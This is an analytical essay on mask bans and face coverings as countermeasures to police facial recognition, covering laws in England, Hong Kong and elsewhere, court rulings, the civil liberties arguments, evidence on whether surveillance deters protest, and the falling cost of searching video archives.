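Operators can also counter masks with legal rules instead of new software. If a camera can't recognise someone wearing a scarf, an officer with the legal power to do so can order them to remove it, and the existing software can then scan their uncovered face.

Four kinds of law deal with face coverings. A general ban, like France's since 2010, forbids people to cover their faces in public, with exceptions such as motorcycle helmets. A protest ban applies only to demonstrations. Germany has had one since 1985, and it also covers people on their way to a demonstration, which is where London police placed their cameras in May 2026. Under a removal power, wearing a mask is lawful until an officer orders the wearer to take it off. The fourth kind of law punishes a crime more heavily if the offender wore a mask. In the Australian state of Victoria,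 covering the face raises the maximum sentence for violent disorder from 10 years to 15.

Heavier sentences for masked offenders do little to help live cameras identify people, because the mask stays on until police arrest the wearer for something else. A police power to order masks removed helps only if officers are close enough to give the order. A ban can persuade people to leave their masks at home.

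### Laws older than the cameras

New York State passed its ban on face coverings in 1845, after disputes between landlords and tenants. Many other American laws date from the mid-twentieth century, when states and towns wanted to stop violence by hooded members of the Ku Klux Klan. Italy passed its ban in 1975, during years of political violence. The lawmakers wanted witnesses and police to be able to recognise people.

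Newer laws have followed waves of protest, some within months.

| Law | What it forbids | Main exceptions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, April 2019 | Covering the face at a disorderly demonstration | Legitimate reasons | About 5 months after the protests began |
| Hong Kong, October 2019 | Covering the face at marches and gatherings, lawful or not | Work, health, religion | About 4 months after the protests began |
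| Nassau County, New York, August 2024 | Covering the face in public | Health, religion | About 10 months after the Gaza protests began |
| England and Wales, June 2026 | Covering the face in an area police have designated for a protest | Work, health, religion | 16 months after the bill; masked protests are much older |

Hong Kong's ban carried up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. It also covered face paint, so protesters could not legally have replaced their masks with makeup designed to confuse cameras. Anyone who refused an order to uncover their face faced a further charge, with up to six months in prison. In June 2024 North Carolina instead raised the punishment for crimes committed while masked.

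None of these governments appears to have given face recognition as a reason. The British government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), mentions only protesters who hide their identity to avoid conviction and who put masks back on after officers make them unmask. But a ban still helps face recognition, because police recordings then show protesters' bare faces.

### Mask-free zones in England and Wales

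British police already had a removal power under a 1994 act. Once a senior officer has authorised its use in an area, any constable there can order people to remove items that the constable reasonably believes they are wearing mainly to hide their identity. Whetton (2025), in *Legislating against concealing identity at protests*, reports that police complained that people obeyed, moved to another part of the crowd and covered up again, and that officers couldn't tell who had already received an order.

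The new offence, in force since 29 June 2026, removes the need for an order. An inspector can designate an area for 24 hours if they reasonably believe that a protest there is likely to involve offences and that a ban would help prevent them. A superintendent can add another 24 hours. Police must take reasonable steps to tell the public. Anyone who then wears something that conceals their identity in a public place in the area risks a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both.

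The old power depended on why the officer thought someone was wearing a mask. The new offence, as worded, does not require the wearer to intend to hide, or even to be taking part in the protest. The English act has defences for health, religious observance and work, which the accused has to prove. It has no defence for people who cover their faces against the weather, whom Danish law exempts.

According to the factsheet, people who cover their faces for those three reasons "will not be criminalised". But the civil liberties group Liberty points out in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the defence applies only after an arrest or when prosecutors decide whether to charge. The wording of the act supports Liberty, since it offers the defence to "a person charged". Someone wearing a niqab or a medical mask should avoid conviction, but could first be arrested and held in a police cell.

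So far, police seem to have used the offence more gently than its wording allows. Before one Bristol protest, Avon and Somerset Police (2026) promised to give people a chance to uncover their faces or leave before arresting anyone. Kent Police announced a similar approach for a 24-hour ban on 25 July that covered Dover and several nearby villages.

### What the first bans achieved

In Bristol on 8 August, around 300 officers policed about 150 protesters and 300 counter-protesters. Avon and Somerset Police's *Multiple arrests made following a protest in Bristol* (2026) lists ten arrests. Six were for concealing identity, three of them for that alone. Commanders thought they saw fewer covered faces than at earlier protests, but nobody published a count.

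For comparison, Greater Manchester Police made one arrest under the older removal power among about 1,000 demonstrators in April. The new offence may lead to more arrests, or the Bristol crowd may have included more people in masks.

Two protests in September showed that the new offence depends heavily on advance notice. On 5 September a masked crowd arrived at the port of Dover without warning. In *South Coast protests*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that the crowd numbered around 150 and that police had made no arrests. Kent's assistant chief constable said that covering one's face is not in itself an offence, according to Sky News' *Officers injured and vehicles damaged during anti-migrant protest in Portsmouth* (2026). That is true outside a designated area. The act lets an inspector designate an area on the spot, even orally, but the police would still have had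 to tell the crowd about the designation.

The next evening more than 200 people, many in black clothes and masks, tried to stop coaches from taking migrants out of Portsmouth. Officers used batons and an incapacitant spray, and again made no arrests that night. AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests* reported that police banned masks at both the anti-immigration rally and the counter-demonstration planned for the following Saturday, 12 September. Parliament had taken 16 months to bring the offence into force, but police could then respond to masked protesters within six days.

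According to Hits Radio's *Portsmouth protests appear to pass peacefully*, only one person at the two gatherings on 12 September wore a mask, a man on a mobility scooter in a plastic one. Officers told him about the ban, and he took the mask off and carried on. The report gives no reason for the mask.

This is the best evidence that a ban can remove masks from a protest. But people unwilling to come without a mask may have stayed at home, and nobody counted them. The police also had hundreds of officers for hundreds of protesters. In Bristol they had two officers for every three people, a ratio that no force could match at a march of 100,000.

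Bans have worked less well elsewhere. In Hong Kong, large crowds marched in masks on the first weekend of the ban. *Maskerede mænd vakte opsigt ved demonstration* (Hougaard, 2026) quotes a photojournalist who saw a large group of demonstrators in Copenhagen, most of them masked. Police did not arrest them, although Denmark has banned masks at demonstrations since 2000. *'Night of darkness'* (Rose, 2026) reports that French police were preparing for masked protesters on Halloween night in 2026, seven years after France banned face coverings at protests.

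British use of these powers is still spreading. Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday's Events* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police authorised the power for events in London on 25 October. Nottingham has approved its own restriction, aimed at "intimidating" use of face coverings, according to West Bridgford Wire's *Nottingham face-covering restriction approved to start on 15 September* (2026). There appear to be no national figures on arrests for the new offence, or on how many of the people arrested had a medical or religious reason. Mistakes seem likely, given that Austrian police wrongly fined several people soon after a ban on face coverings in places such as universities and public transport took effect in 2017.

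### "Little point" in live recognition

Unlike governments, the Scottish Police Federation, which represents police officers, has linked powers to remove face coverings with face recognition. Police Scotland is preparing a business case for live face recognition but has not decided whether to use it. In August 2026 the federation's general secretary, David Kennedy, said there was "little point" in spending millions on the technology if criminals could simply cover their faces. Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings* reports that he wanted a discussion about stronger removal powers, with exemptions for religious, cultural, medical and occupational reasons.

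Kennedy assumes that masks still defeat live cameras. That fits the earlier inference that a strict threshold and a steep camera angle make a masked face hard to match. But his assumption is weak evidence, because Police Scotland's officers have no live cameras to learn this from and the federation was asking for new powers. Companies that sell recognition software have the opposite incentive, to say that masks hardly matter. A proper test of masked volunteers at a police van would show which view is closer to the truth, and Police Scotland could run one before it buys anything.

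Even if masks always worked, it would not follow that there is "little point" in using the cameras. Suppose 100 wanted people walk past a camera on a shopping street and five of them wear masks. The camera loses at most one in 20 of the matches it would otherwise have made. The loss would grow if more wanted people covered their faces, and it could be nearly total in a crowd like the one in Portsmouth. Kennedy's claim therefore probably holds for masked disorder but not for an ordinary Saturday in the town centre.

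The powers he described would not solve the problem either. He wanted them for people suspected of involvement in crime or disorder, but officers beside a live camera usually have no reason to suspect a masked passer-by until the camera has identified that person. For the camera to work on masked people, officers would need the power to unmask any passer-by, including people on no watchlist. English mask-free zones come close to giving them that power, but police can create these zones only for protests.

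### Violence, anonymity and the courts

Supporters of bans argue that masks let people attack others without being caught, and that people behave better when they expect to be identified. GB News' *Protesters who climb on national memorials to face prison* quotes Dal Babu, a former Metropolitan Police chief superintendent, who welcomed the act as a way to deal with demonstrators who use anonymity to attack police. In September 2025, California applied the same accountability argument to police and federal agents, passing a law against their wearing masks during operations.

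No study appears to have separated the effect of a mask ban from the effect of extra officers. The two Portsmouth protests seem to support mask bans, since the masked one was violent and the unmasked one mostly peaceful. But for the unmasked protest, the police had also prepared for a week and kept the two groups apart, and the protesters had no coaches to block.

Whetton replies that British protests are rarely violent. Of nearly 500 arrests at a pro-Palestinian protest in October 2025, only one was for common assault. But arrest figures are a poor measure of violence by masked people, as the first night in Portsmouth shows. Whetton's better argument is that the threshold for a ban is low. The offence the inspector expects need not be violent, so thousands of people can lose their anonymity because of what a few others are likely to do.

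Other protesters may have good reasons to cover their faces. Some fear that employers will learn their political views, and some have insecure immigration status. Whetton describes a case of retaliation in which British police sent the benefits department footage of a disabled anti-fracking protester, apparently to get the protester's payments stopped. Liberty also cites online harassment and the wish to show solidarity, for example by wearing a Palestinian keffiyeh. The act contains no defence for any of these reasons.

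Courts have disagreed about how far a ban can go. In Hong Kong, the main question was whether everyone at a lawful march can lose their anonymity because of what some of them might do later. In November 2019 the High Court ruled against much of the mask regulation, partly because it covered lawful gatherings as well as riots and gave police too broad a power to stop and unmask people. The government suspended enforcement. In December 2020 the Court of Final Appeal upheld the whole ban, reasoning that a government may act before a peaceful gathering turns violent.

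American courts have split too. Georgia's Supreme Court upheld a ban by treating mask-wearing as intimidation, which free speech law does not protect. A federal appeals court upheld New York's old law because a Klan mask added no message to the hood and robe. But a court struck down a ban in Goshen, Indiana, because it held that the constitution protects anonymous speech. That ruling protected the anonymity that someone avoiding a camera wants, whereas the New York court considered whether the mask expressed anything.

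The European Court of Human Rights accepted the general bans in France and Belgium, but it has been stricter with states that convict individual protesters. In 2022 it found that Russia had violated the rights of a woman who wore a balaclava at a peaceful one-person protest, because the Russian courts had ignored the balaclava's meaning. In 2025 it ruled against Germany over a protester's plastic visor. German law treated the visor as protective equipment, so the case did not directly concern anonymity, but the court again wanted evidence of a real threat to public safety. A conviction in an English mask-free zone could face the same test. Two European human rights bodies have already issued guidelines against routine bans without "demonstrable evidence of imminent violence".

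### Covering up in front of a police camera

Away from protests, people in Britain can generally cover their faces as they approach a police camera, and avoiding one is not an offence. Before its early trials, the Metropolitan Police said officers would not treat people as suspicious merely for declining to be scanned.

Practice did not always match this. At a trial in Romford, east London, in early 2019, officers stopped a man who had pulled his clothing up over the lower part of his face as he passed. They photographed him anyway and, after he argued and swore, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. They probably would not have stopped him if he had not covered his face. Police forces do not appear to publish how often this happens, and one well-known case can't show whether it is common.

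A covered face is also poor evidence that someone is wanted. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. If half of the wanted people cover their faces, and so do 1% of everyone else, officers will see about 105 covered faces, only five of them belonging to wanted people. Stopping all 105 would catch those five, but officers would also question about 100 people who covered their faces for privacy, for warmth or to hide a cold sore.

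## What the contest implies for civil liberties

The man in Romford covered his face to avoid a camera, and officers photographed him anyway. The camera may never have recognised him, but only a rule could have stopped the officers. His case fits a broader argument about what anonymity in public should depend on:

1. Low-tech countermeasures work only some of the time.
2. They become less effective as operators improve their systems.
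3. When one fails, the wearer usually loses more than the operator loses when it works.
4. Anonymity in public must therefore rest on rules that restrain operators, rather than on disguise.

The conclusion needs two further assumptions: that anonymity in public is worth protecting, and that rules protect it better than disguises do.

The American scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger use the idea of obscurity to defend the value of anonymity. Information is obscure when it is hard to obtain or interpret, even if it isn't secret. Dozens of people may see a woman walk into an addiction clinic, but few know who she is. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, argues that face recognition ends the anonymity of video and lets operators combine recordings into detailed psychological profiles. The woman's obscurity was incomplete, since a neighbour might have recognised her, but it protected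 her because identifying everyone who went in was impractical.

### When partial protection is enough

A countermeasure that often fails can still be worth using. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum defend what they call obfuscation, which means adding misleading signals to make the real one harder to find. They illustrate it with a spider that fills its web with crude decoys of itself. When a wasp strikes a decoy, the spider gains the second or two it needs to escape. Their earlier paper *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* counts simply adding to an adversary's time or costs as a reason to use obfuscation.

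Brunton and Nissenbaum also point out that refusing to be recorded is rarely a real choice. Someone who tried would have to live far from centres of business and do without many kinds of credit and insurance. A commuter who has to change trains under a camera has similarly little choice.

This objection to the first premise is good for someone with a brief need, such as getting past a police van, but weaker for someone a detective may look for in the same recording next month. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the Yale Law Journal, calls obfuscation "at most a second-best kind of privacy", and Brunton and Nissenbaum present it as one tool alongside laws and customs. Partial protection is also unequal, since a system's misses cluster among certain people and the same scarf may hide one marcher but not another.

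Overconfidence can also cancel the benefit. Suppose a mask cuts a protester's risk of being identified at a march from 20% to 5%. If feeling safer leads them to attend four marches instead of one, their risk of being identified at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

### Moves and counter-moves

The sociologist Gary Marx wrote the best-known account of how watchers and the people they watch respond to each other. *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe* (Marx, 2009) is named after a trick for beating a lie detector by stepping on a tack hidden in one's shoe, which fails when the examiner tells people to take their shoes off. Marx lists 12 moves that people make against surveillance, including avoiding it, blocking it and masking their identity. Watchers respond in four main ways: improving their technology, creating uncertainty (through random checks or deception, for example), using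 several methods at once, and introducing new rules and penalties.

Marx describes a "moving equilibrium" between surveillance operators and the people resisting them, in which neither side's inventions give it a lasting advantage. If he is right, the second premise is too pessimistic, because people can invent new countermeasures as fast as operators defeat the old ones. The evidence on adaptation partly supports him, more strongly for coverings that hide the face than for patterns that exploit a flaw in the software.

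An operator whose software can't identify masked people can still turn to penalties. A mask that defeated every algorithm would be of little use in an English mask-free zone, where police can arrest the wearer. The better a covering works, the more its value depends on whether the law lets people wear it. This supports the argument's conclusion, though for a reason other than the second premise.

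### Who pays for a failure

A protester whose mask fails may lose a job or a visa, while an operator who misses one face loses one match among thousands. The consequences are just as unequal when the system misidentifies someone. According to the High Court of Justice in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), London police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 after their system matched him to a picture of his brother. They threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The police recorded another false alert, and Thompson says he now fears that it will happen again.

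A disguise sometimes harms someone other than the person wearing it. American police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he did not commit after software matched him to a grainy picture of someone in a hood with a partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail, the Federation of American Scientists reports, and needed two years to clear his name. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States.

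The third premise has exceptions. Most people in scarves are on no watchlist and lose nothing if the scarf fails, while an operator who misses a man on his way to kill someone has failed badly. Operators can also be penalized for false matches. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and in one case staff searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators then banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid was penalized because a regulator had the power to do so, so this exception also depends on a rule.

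### A political problem made personal

Surveillance scholar Torin Monahan objects to anti-surveillance fashion even when it works, because it leaves the cameras in place. In the National Communication Association's *Resisting Surveillance Through Art* (2015), he criticises the makeup project CV Dazzle for comparing people to animals that need camouflage to survive. The comparison treats surveillance as a fact of nature, so that anyone who fails to adapt is prey and perhaps has only themselves to blame. Monahan adds that there is no universal "we" under surveillance, since police and welfare agencies watch some groups much more closely than others. Designs modelled mainly by privileged white people, he argues, can hide that difference.

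Keyes (2021), in *Now You See It*, is harsher and calls such makeup "an individualistic fashion statement masquerading as effectual tech resistance".

Monahan is right that an anti-surveillance shirt can't change who ends up on a watchlist, but it is less clear that wearing one makes people less likely to campaign for a law. *Resistance in the data-driven society* (Milan, 2024) treats self-defence and avoidance as tactics that exist alongside advocacy campaigns, and one person can easily do both. Marx asked when private acts of resistance grow into organised ones and when they replace them, and noted that hardly anyone had studied this systematically. There still appears to be no study that tracks whether buyers of such clothing become more or less politically active. A student who fears deportation next week also needs protection sooner than Parliament or Congress could pass a law.

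### If many people mask together

Monahan also describes a project in which many people could wear lifelike masks of the artist Leo Selvaggio. Brunton and Nissenbaum mention an older version of the idea, the "collective name". Many people used the name Captain Swing, for example, so that nobody could attribute an act to any one of them.

Masks protect people more when many wear them, even if each mask is no more effective. Suppose police have 200 hours to identify people in recordings of a march, and that identifying one person takes ten minutes if the face is bare and ten hours if it is masked. They could identify 1,200 people if nobody wore a mask, but only 20 if everyone did.

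| Marchers | Time needed to name all of them | Share police can name in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with bare faces | 167 hours | 100% |
| 10 in masks | 100 hours | 100% |
| 1,000 in masks | 10,000 hours | 2% |

Masks don't protect ten people from determined police, but they do protect a crowd of 1,000, because police don't have time to identify everyone. So the first premise is less true of crowds than of individuals. Masks still don't protect anyone police particularly want, such as an organiser, because police can spend all 200 hours on that person.

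Collective masking is also hard to start. The first few people to cover their faces stand out, so each has a reason to wait for others. A mask ban gives them another reason to wait, and the only people still wearing masks may be those willing to risk arrest.

Anonymity also has a political drawback. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a 2026 paper from the Austrian institute oiip, examines whether protest by people who shield themselves can become an effective alternative to mass protest, or whether surveillance will give governments a lasting advantage. A march often persuades politicians by showing them that people such as nurses and pensioners care enough to turn up, which a masked crowd can't do.

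### The case for identifying people

A mask protects a protester who throws a brick as well as one who holds a placard. Rules can treat the two differently, for example by letting police search only for the brick thrower. People who want attackers caught therefore have a reason to prefer such rules to masks, even if they care little about anonymity.

Identification has considerable benefits. According to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*, the Metropolitan Police credit the technology with 2,100 arrests since 2024, including the arrests of 100 sex offenders, and with charges or cautions for 1,400 people. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children. These totals don't show how many of these people police would have found without the technology. But a victim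 benefits when a camera helps put their attacker in custody, and an argument for anonymity has to take account of that.

Most people in England and Wales also support police use of face recognition, with 64% in favour and 11% opposed in the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The survey took a random sample of 3,920 people in January 2025 and had a 40% response rate. Even among people who did not trust the police at all, only 39% were opposed. Slightly more people accepted live recognition at protests and demonstrations (64%) than on high streets and in shopping centres (61%).

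This support is conditional, however. Only 24% thought it always acceptable for police to use live recognition to find suspects, and only 14% thought so for areas with little crime. In May, GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (2026) reported a poll in which almost 60% of Britons saw the technology as a step towards a surveillance state. Majority approval also can't settle whether police should use it at protests, because protesters often belong to a minority whose cause most people dislike.

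### Does surveillance deter lawful protest?

The best quantitative evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of political unrest with local police contracts for face recognition. Police buy more of the technology after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not isolate its effect. The study instead uses weather, which affects the likelihood of unrest but doesn't depend on what police have bought. If face recognition suppresses unrest, weather that favours unrest should produce less of it where police have more of the technology.

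Favorable weather increased unrest less in places where police had bought more face recognition. In a place with an average amount of the technology, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather favorable to unrest raised the number of unrest events by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had bought one standard deviation more of it, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter less. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, the rise was less than half as large. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did face recognition bought by agencies other than the police, which suggests that the effect didn't come from richer or better-run local governments.

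The one-quarter figure is imprecise, since its standard error is consistent with anything from almost no effect to about a half. The events included threats and public demands as well as protests, and the study did not separate lawful protest from the rest.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar result with a different method. It located cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures of China and compared them with the sites of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, but the number of cameras alone made no reliable difference. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests appear to have moved a few streets away. The paper suggests that face recognition lets the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. If so, much of the effect comes from early police intervention rather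 than fear, and wearing a mask on the day would be too late to help.

Neither study provides much evidence about a country where protest is legal and courts are independent. The Home Office asked people whether they would enter a public area if they knew police were using live recognition there. Two-thirds said it would make no difference, 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time in it, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away. The question was hypothetical and did not mention protests, where people may have more to fear from being identified.

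Experiments support the general mechanism. Festic, Buchi and colleagues found, in a representative sample, that people censor themselves online when they are aware of data collection. Searching online differs greatly from joining a march, though, and no study appears to have compared turnout at similar marches in a democracy with and without live recognition. A small effect would be very hard to detect. If 4% of 10,000 marchers stayed home, the crowd would shrink by 400, less than the usual error in a crowd estimate.

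American law also makes this harm difficult to take to court. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court held that a "subjective chill" did not entitle people to sue over the Army's monitoring of Vietnam War protesters. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* notes that later cases have narrowed the ruling, for example where the government makes public what it collected.

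### What courts and laws have achieved

Whether rules protect people better than disguises depends on the rules and who enforces them. In Britain, the first important ruling came in 2020, when Ed Bridges won a case against South Wales Police in the Court of Appeal. The court found that the force's policy lacked clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras, but it did not object to scanning crowds as such.

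The Metropolitan Police later wrote a more detailed policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged it. The policy allows officers to use live facial recognition at crime hotspots and places where missing people may be, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. Before each deployment, officers have to consider whether it could deter lawful protest. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed the challenge, finding that these limits were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

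The court judged only whether the policy was lawful, so it refused expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they work. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate and brought no separate claim of discrimination. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) says this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reports that the claimants planned to appeal.

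Twenty-five days after the judgment, the force used live recognition on people who were probably heading for the Unite the Kingdom march. The duty to consider protest did not prevent this, though it may be one reason the force did not use the cameras on the route itself. Together, the two cases require British police to have clear rules, but they don't settle how strict those rules must be.

The European Court of Human Rights went further in Glukhin v. Russia (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of him online, apparently used face recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles. The European court found that Russia had violated his rights to free expression and private life, and held that using such intrusive technology against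 a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, so the ruling did little for protesters in Moscow, and a mask might have protected them better. In countries that still accept the court's judgments, including Britain, the ruling gives protesters an argument that neither of the British cases did.

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest text of the four. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live recognition in public places, except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Gikay (2025), in *Policing Facial Recognition*,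 points out that police can therefore still use it for crimes such as terrorism. But they could not use it to look for someone wanted for shoplifting, as London police can at a crime hotspot.

The Act is more lenient about searching recordings afterwards, which is how investigators made most of the known identifications of protesters. Searches must be linked to a specific crime, and police generally must request approval within 48 hours. These limits were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

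Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that limits with exceptions are not enough and only a ban will do, because harmless uses get people used to the technology and current American laws speed up the slide towards mass surveillance. London's experience fits this worry, since police avoided live facial recognition at one Unite the Kingdom event but used it near the next. However, of the 306 people in the Home Office survey who first said that police should never use live recognition to find suspects, 54% accepted it for murder. Hartzog might reply that such exceptions are how the slide begins, but a ban would also be hard to keep if it stopped police from finding a murderer.

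### When software can review every recording

Most people in a recording stay anonymous because nobody has time to look for them. A city with 10,000 cameras that keeps video for 31 days would hold 7.4 million hours of it, which about 4,100 people would need a year to watch. If software could review an hour of video for 10 pence, reviewing the whole archive would cost £744,000. The 10 pence figure is illustrative because no public source gives the real price, but how fast the price falls matters more than the starting price.

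In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on tests of AI models and doesn't cover video analysis, which also requires moving and storing huge files, so the table includes a much slower fall in cost for comparison.

| Time from now | Cost if it halves each year | Cost if it falls 13-fold each year |
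|---|---|---|
| Now | £744,000 | £744,000 |
| 1 year | £372,000 | £57,000 |
| 2 years | £186,000 | £4,400 |
| 3 years | £93,000 | £340 |

Even at the slower rate, a search that only a murder inquiry could justify today would soon fit the budget of a burglary investigation. Collective masking would also lose much of its value. If software cut the time needed to identify a masked marcher from ten hours to 12 minutes, the police in the earlier example could identify all 1,000 marchers in their 200 hours.

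Cheap searches would also produce many errors. If each of the 10,000 cameras sees 2,000 faces a day, the archive holds 620 million sightings. At the false alert rate that the National Physical Laboratory measured, comparing them all with a police watchlist would produce about 105,000 false alerts. Checking them at five minutes each would take nearly 9,000 hours. An operator would be tempted to leave that to software too, and people like Thompson would then have to explain themselves more often.

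Rules written for live cameras don't deal with later searches of recorded video. The Metropolitan Police delete the biometric data of unmatched faces immediately, and the court counted safeguards like this in the policy's favour. But if an operator keeps the video, software can compute the same data again for almost nothing. Protecting anonymity therefore depends on rules about how long operators keep recordings and what they may search them for.

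Deleting recordings early also has a drawback, because they can clear people as well as incriminate them. American police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false face match. She was eight months pregnant, and the surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.
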